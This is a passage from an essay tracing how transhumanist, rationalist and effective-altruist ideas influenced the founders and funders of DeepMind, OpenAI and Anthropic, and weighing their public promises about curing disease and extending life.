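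According to the *Book review*, Thiel had stopped putting new money into DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and, to the reviewer's surprise, too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to build Skype and later funded research on the dangers of AI, also invested. He thought the title of the discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* somewhat misleading, and explained there that his fund had joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake would have been worth about £4 million when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

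### What DeepMind's leaders want

Hassabis's stated aims have changed little. He says he meant "everything else" to cover the big questions in science and medicine, including the nature of time and reality. He chose protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, because solving it would help both biology and drug discovery. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it, and the company gave away about 200 million predicted structures.

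His promises about health have become bolder. He said on the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. He told Wired the same year that AGI could bring cures for terrible diseases and much longer, healthier lives, and spoke of people colonising the galaxy. At Stanford he predicted that we will look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

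Extropians would have recognised all of this. But many people who have never heard of Max More also want to cure disease, and hopes of settling the galaxy are common in the science fiction that Hassabis read as a boy. His stated aims match the Extropians' on longer life and space, but uploading minds and creating posthumans have no comparable place in his account of what DeepMind is for.

Legg has said more in public about danger than about longer life. In 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He is now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and is listed last among the fourteen authors on *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about what might come after AGI. The paper sets a very high bar for superintelligence, comparing it with large organisations instead of the best individual. A superintelligence would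 have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could in theory build a superintelligence to do the work.

DeepMind's researchers then caution that even such a system would not be omnipotent. It might not be able to "cure" ageing (the quotation marks are theirs), upload brains or rearrange matter with tiny robots. The list is close to Bostrom's 2003 list of things a superintelligence would probably develop quickly.

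The paper treats the Singularity as a question about growth rates. In exponential growth a quantity doubles in a fixed time. If AI speeds up AI research, growth may instead be hyperbolic, with the growth rate rising as the quantity x itself rises:

dx/dt = kx²

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, and x becomes infinite after a finite time. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and diminishing returns to slow the growth long before that, though they say nobody knows when.

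They credit the idea to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who worked on AI from its beginnings in the 1950s. Legg wrote his master's thesis on Solomonoff's theory of prediction in 1996, so he could have come across the Singularity in the academic literature without reading *Extropy*. He certainly had contacts with transhumanists, but that does not prove he got the idea from them.

One of the paper's stranger passages describes a proposal by Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor and a co-author, in which digital intelligences live in a virtual world and death matters little because a perfect backup exists. The paper presents this as one of several possible societies and leaves the place of humans in it for others to work out. A critic could reasonably worry about that omission, though describing a posthuman society is different from trying to create one.

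### Musk, Altman and the fear of Google

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cannot have been the source of Musk's worry about AI, though he is often said to have started OpenAI because of it. When he recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, he had already invested in DeepMind. Early that year, months before the book came out, he had also tried to buy the company, supposedly to protect it on humanity's behalf. More likely, he found in the book better arguments and a respectable authority to cite. Goertzel told MIT Technology Review that Bostrom had taken Yudkowsky's concepts and presented them in an acceptable way.

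Musk also argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Page's view was closer to the more extreme forms of transhumanism than anything in OpenAI's founding statement, and Musk wanted a rival lab partly because he disliked Page's view.

Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, came to the subject through similar reading. In a February 2015 blog post he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic. In the second part he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. The acknowledgement shows that Altman was in contact with the rationalists ten months before OpenAI began.

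The best-known evidence is weaker. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, "was critical in the decision to start openai", and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was in a position to know, but he was also teasing a man who wanted the whole industry shut down, and he was writing more than seven years after OpenAI's founding. His tweet supports the claim that Yudkowsky mattered, but doesn't establish that he was critical to the decision.

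Messages from the time, made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, suggest that the main concern was Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In early 2016, after OpenAI had started, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Hagey reports that Altman had also discussed DeepMind's progress with Thiel.

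In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI promised to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free from the need to make a profit. It said that it was hard to fathom both how much human-level AI could help and how much damage it could do. The statement does not mention immortality or uploading. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

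Musk, Altman, Thiel and others pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, which later said that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from everyone else. Thiel is the most direct link between the Singularity Institute's donors and OpenAI's. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, gave $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. OpenAI was more than a year old by then, so this money bought a say in how to run the lab but did not help create it.

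### Altman on merging with machines and living longer

Altman's aims are much more recognisably transhumanist than OpenAI's. In "The Merge", an essay from December 2017, he wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He thought we could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with it. A merger might involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought merging was probably our best hope, because he expected two species that both want to dominate the planet to come into conflict.

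Altman, like Max More and the other Extropians, recommended that humans turn into something else. The Extropians wanted to become posthuman because they expected it to be wonderful, whereas Altman's argument was more about survival. He wrote as though people would need to do it to avoid losing.

In 2018 the journalist Antonio Regalado reported that Altman was one of 25 people who had each put down $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a company that wanted to preserve brains well enough that someone might later recover their memories. The company planned to pump embalming chemicals into terminally ill patients while they were still alive, which would kill them. Altman told Regalado, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." This remark is more revealing than the deposit because he was stating an expectation about his own future. The deposit was refundable and small for a rich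 investor, and Y Combinator had backed the company.

His investment in Retro Biosciences was much larger. Regalado reported in 2023 that Altman had put $180 million into the company, which hopes to add ten years to healthy human life. Altman said he had divided nearly all his liquid wealth between Retro and Helion, a nuclear fusion company. Ten extra years would not make anyone posthuman, and they are far fewer than the 1,400 in Bostrom's calculation.

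For several years these were Altman's private interests, but OpenAI itself has since become involved. In 2025 it announced that it had worked with Retro to train a small model to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, a possible step towards rejuvenating tissue. In January 2026 it invested in Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded to connect brains with computers. OpenAI now spends a very small share of its money on recognisably transhumanist projects. None of this shows why Altman helped to start the lab in 2015, since the essay and investments all came later. His writing from that year is about the danger of AI and about Google.

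### Careers, rivalry and money at OpenAI

Most of OpenAI's technical founders had ordinary careers in machine learning. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, had studied with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and worked at Google. John Schulman came from robotics research at Berkeley, Andrej Karpathy from computer vision at Stanford, Durk Kingma from Amsterdam and Wojciech Zaremba from New York University. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. They could have held transhumanist views in private, but their careers do not suggest that the movement placed them at OpenAI.

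Several of them did come to talk about AGI with fervour. Colleagues say that Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at meetings. When MIT Technology Review asked why he had turned to controlling the technology, he said his motive was self-interest, because he did not want a superintelligence to go rogue, and a person could share that motive whatever they thought about immortality.

The lawsuit's documents also include a September 2017 email in which Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI, the same power he feared Hassabis would have. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They had worked with Altman for nearly two years and could not tell what he wanted, so outsiders should be careful about inferring his motives from an essay.

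Money was also a consideration from the start. Altman's 2015 proposal included start-up-like pay if the project worked. In a 2017 diary entry, Brockman asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. OpenAI has complained that Musk's lawyers quoted the diary selectively, and wanting money doesn't rule out other motives. But the entry counts against Torres's recent claim that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, because it could not raise enough in donations to pay for computing power.

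### How warnings about AI helped to start the labs

Yudkowsky spent years telling people that superintelligence would probably kill them, and some of his listeners set out to build it. This was partly because a warning about AGI and a pitch for funding it both start from the claim that AGI is possible and would change the world. Goertzel, who did some work for Thiel's hedge fund in the 2000s, told MIT Technology Review that he had tried to drum AGI into Thiel's head while Yudkowsky was also telling Thiel that it would kill everybody. Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about almost everything else, but they shared the claim that an investor needed to believe.

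The rest of the explanation is an argument that Legg made in 2008 and Altman made again in 2015:

1. AGI is possible and extremely dangerous.
2. Somebody is going to build it whatever we do.
3. It would be better if careful people built it first.
4. We are careful people, so we should build it.

Yudkowsky supplied the argument's first step but rejected its conclusion. In 2008 he said nobody yet knew enough to be careful in the way that mattered, and he now thinks governments could stop everyone. The fourth step is the weakest, because each founder was judging his own carefulness. Musk did not trust Hassabis, and Sutskever and Brockman did not trust Musk. Each time, the distrust was a reason to have another lab or another person in charge.

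According to Mallaby, Hassabis agreed with the safety theorists that a single project without competitors had the best chance of building safe AI, and he imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre. In 2015, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX and heard its plans. Both then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him.

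So Yudkowsky and Bostrom did influence the two labs, but through people who did the opposite of what Yudkowsky advised. We can infer little from the founders' shared reading about what they wanted from AGI. Thiel also thought Yudkowsky had influenced OpenAI. According to Hagey's reporting, he warned Altman at a dinner in late 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of the company's staff to believe in AI safety, and Altman tried not to roll his eyes.

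## Anthropic: Kurzweil, effective altruism and the promise of longer lives

Anthropic, like OpenAI, was founded by people who did not trust the leading lab at the time. Dario Amodei, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and five other colleagues. He told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that he had lost confidence in the company's leadership. He was a small child when the first issue of *Extropy* came out, and the Extropy Institute closed in 2006, around the time he became interested in AI, so anything he took from the Extropians came through their successors.

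### Kurzweil at Princeton

In November 2026 the New York Times published a profile of Amodei by Ryan Mac and three colleagues, which Estadão also ran in Portuguese as *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*. The profile begins in 2007 at Princeton, where Amodei, then 24, had just finished reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He told a visiting school friend, Colin Heckman, that the Singularity might come within their lifetimes. Heckman remembers that Amodei was obsessed and insisted that people had to build AI the right way or humanity would be finished.

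Daniela Amodei gives a slightly earlier date. She told Bloomberg Businessweek that the book first got her brother interested in AI while he was in college, and he graduated in 2006. Either way, the book did not make him change careers. He was formally a physics student, as The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026) notes, but he spent his doctorate studying nerve cells in the retinas of salamanders. He took his first job in AI in 2014, after neural networks had begun to do well at computer vision. The book may have prepared him to take those results seriously.

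The same book had a stronger effect on Amodei's best-known critic. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls being horrified by it in about 2006, then coming to believe that nothing could stop superintelligence, and later working as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. Torres now rejects that belief, but Amodei expresses a similar one in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that powerful AI was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor.

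According to the Times, Amodei was also absorbed in two blogs, Overcoming Bias and Accelerating Future. Hanson and Yudkowsky, both former members of the Extropian list, were then writing Overcoming Bias. Michael Anissimov, who wrote Accelerating Future, later worked for the Singularity Institute. Amodei's reading of former list members is better evidence than a teenager's enthusiasm for Kurzweil, but much weaker than Legg's talks and prize.

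### The founders and effective altruism

The Times also found Amodei on the forums of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He has said he was an early GiveWell donor and learned from it how much more effective some health charities are than others. GiveWell did not come from the Extropians. Two hedge fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, started it in 2007, and Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012.

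By the time Dario Amodei was at OpenAI, the charity evaluators and the people worried about AI knew each other well. The Times reports that all seven of Anthropic's founders had moved in rationalist and effective altruist circles, and Bloomberg Businessweek reports that four of them had shared a house in San Francisco. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela. The closest link between Anthropic's management and Yudkowsky's old Singularity Institute is Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute before moving to Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

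Anthropic's founders now keep some distance from the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, which had become awkward for companies after Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, was convicted of fraud. But all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as committed effective altruists might.

Dario Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky more substantially. He took the subject and much of his alarm from the rationalists, but he does not share their certainty. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he discusses the usual argument for doom, that AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks people mistake this vague argument for a proof. In his experience, AI models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal.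 He still thinks some of those personalities could be dangerous enough to threaten humanity.

### Tallinn's round and Bankman-Fried's

Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Tallinn had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, so Yudkowsky and Tallinn connect the Extropian list to this money. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main donor, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt, who was not an effective altruist, had been impressed by Amodei on a visit in 2018. He urged Amodei to set up a normal start-up instead of a company with a legal duty to a public mission, but Amodei refused.

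Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, in April 2022. His bankrupt company later sold its stake. The two rounds together come to about 5% of the $14 billion that investors had put into Anthropic by spring 2025, but they mattered more than that share suggests. People close to effective altruism invested at a time when, Schmidt told Bloomberg Businessweek, the accepted view was that Anthropic would never raise enough money to compete.

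Tallinn and Moskovitz had both funded AI safety research for years, and Anthropic promised to do more of it, so they had reason to back the company even if they did not want immortality. But Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic was dealing with dangerous stuff and that he was not sure it, or anyone, should be.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He dislikes the term AGI, which he thinks has picked up too much hype. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't expect it to transform the world within days, because cells take time to grow and experiments take time to run. His timetable for medicine comes from a rough calculation:

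1. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
2. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, and they often come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.
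3. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.
4. Ten times the usual rate for five to ten years gives 50 to 100 years of progress.

The second step is the weakest. If a few people make most discoveries, talent is scarce today, but something else might hold biology back once there were millions of geniuses. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* suggests that biology may lack enough good data to train such an AI or use it fully. Amodei, however, has in mind a virtual biologist who designs and directs experiments as well as analysing existing data. These experiments would produce more data, though only as fast as the cells and animals allow.

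Amodei expects, among other results, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. The last figure extends a trend: life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another century of progress might double it again. But much of the first increase came from saving children, and it hardly changed how long the very oldest people live. Amodei knows this, but says in a footnote that he is willing to trust the trend. He also mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. These examples show that evolution has not fixed one limit for all animals, but they are poor evidence about what drugs could do for humans.

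To get people to 150, medicine would have to slow ageing itself, as the Extropians hoped, because curing diseases one by one would not be enough. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because most of the people saved would be old and soon die of something else. Amodei adds that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", with treatments improving fast enough to keep them alive for as long as they like, though he warns that biology may not allow it. He repeated the forecast to a panel at Davos in January 2025, saying that doubling the human lifespan was "not at all crazy" and might take five to ten years with AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

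### Biological and morphological freedom

In *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, Torres (2026) argues that such promises conceal a more radical aim. Torres's main evidence is another prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that people will fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction. Amodei calls this "biological freedom" and says that everyone should have the power to choose what they want to become. Torres thinks this is just a less weird name for "morphological freedom", which Extropians saw as a civil right to transform oneself, even into a posthuman.

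Max More introduced that phrase in the early 1990s, and his fellow Extropian Anders Sandberg wrote its best-known defence. Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* starts from rights that most people accept. He argues that if people have a right to freedom and to their own bodies, they also have a right to change their bodies when their pursuit of happiness requires it. His examples are mild: dyeing one's hair, changing sex, taking antibiotics, having surgery. The Transhumanist Bill of Rights, which the Center for Genetics and Society quotes in a critical article, goes much further. It gives the same freedom to cyborgs and artificial intelligences, and covers changes to intelligence as well as to the body.

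The two freedoms overlap, and Amodei's phrase "what they want to become" suggests he is thinking about more than weight loss. But Sandberg claims a right not to be stopped, while Amodei wants everyone to have the means, and spends much of the essay worrying that poor countries will go without. On this point he is closer to James Hughes, the socialist who helped run the World Transhumanist Association, than to More. He also presents biological freedom as a continuation of birth control, fertility treatment and weight management, which people use without wanting to be posthuman.

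Torres could make a stronger case from what Amodei writes about the mind. Amodei predicts all three changes that Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* urged: longer life, sharper minds and much greater well-being. He thinks mental abilities can probably be improved across the board, and that people could spend much more of their lives feeling inspiration, love or "meditative peace". Amodei does not mention the letter and may not have read it, but the Extropians wanted much the same changes.

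He is more cautious about mind uploading. In 2024 he wrote that it was almost certainly possible in principle, linking to a technical report by Sandberg and Bostrom, but that it would probably take more than ten years even with powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he says that uploads "might someday" help humanity transcend its physical limits, but that they carry risks he finds disquieting. He is more hopeful about raising human intelligence, though he worries that smarter people might be less stable or hungrier for power.

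At the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and about a "sci-fi" tone full of uploaded minds and space travel. He adds that he isn't calling those technologies impossible. He says the tone puts most people off and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. His concern about putting people off gives Torres some support, since it shows him choosing his words to suit the public. His objection to the unstated assumptions is a real disagreement with the subculture. Despite his complaint about sci-fi, he ends with the Culture, Iain M. Banks's fictional society, whose citizens live for centuries and can change sex at will. He praises its values of fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy.

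### Is curing disease a public face?

Torres calls Amodei's talk of disease a marketing strategy, meant to make people think he is on "Team Human". If so, Amodei would be expected to say something different in private. But Bloomberg Businessweek reports that he published *Machines of Loving Grace* inside Anthropic before releasing it publicly, and that the company now prints pocket-sized copies for its staff.

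He has also turned down a chance to use this strategy. In August 2026, Cory Weinberg of The Information reported that, at a private meeting with investors and advisers, a board member had suggested improving AI's poor public image with a campaign about benefits such as drug discovery (the account is available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面*, 2026). Amodei refused on the spot because he thought the matter too existential for that kind of advertising. Anthropic's television advertisement during that summer's World Cup opened with bleak images, including a row of tombstones. Weinberg also reported that Amodei had asked the company's economists to model what the Singularity would do to American GDP and unemployment. He evidently still thinks about Kurzweil's idea, both as a hope and as a problem for the labour market.

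By November, when he was trying to sell shares to investors, Amodei was less reluctant to talk about cures. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that in a 42-minute video he told them that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He had been more careful in his 2024 essay, allowing that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. In another recent video, which Torres quotes, he said it might take five, ten or fifteen years and that he did not know exactly.

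Anthropic has its own drug programmes and six research partners, but most of the work has not reached human trials. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed a similar claim, that AI could cure 90% of diseases in seven years, as "complete BS". Vertex had tried about 50 AI firms on a database of 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. Amodei is predicting what much better systems than those Vertex tested will do. Still, a new drug usually takes about ten years to develop, so Amodei's date requires both discovery and trials to become much faster.

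None of this requires a secret posthuman plan. Amodei says he went into biology because he "wanted to solve the problems of biology, human health". In the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he says that his father died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later, and that this is why he gets angry when people call him a doomer. It is the same kind of loss as that of the last train in Bostrom's fable, but nobody in his position would need to read Bostrom to feel it. This motive explains the promises about disease well, and probably the hope of slowing ageing. It is a weaker explanation for the passages about sharper minds and more frequent transcendence, which seem more likely to reflect what he read at Princeton.
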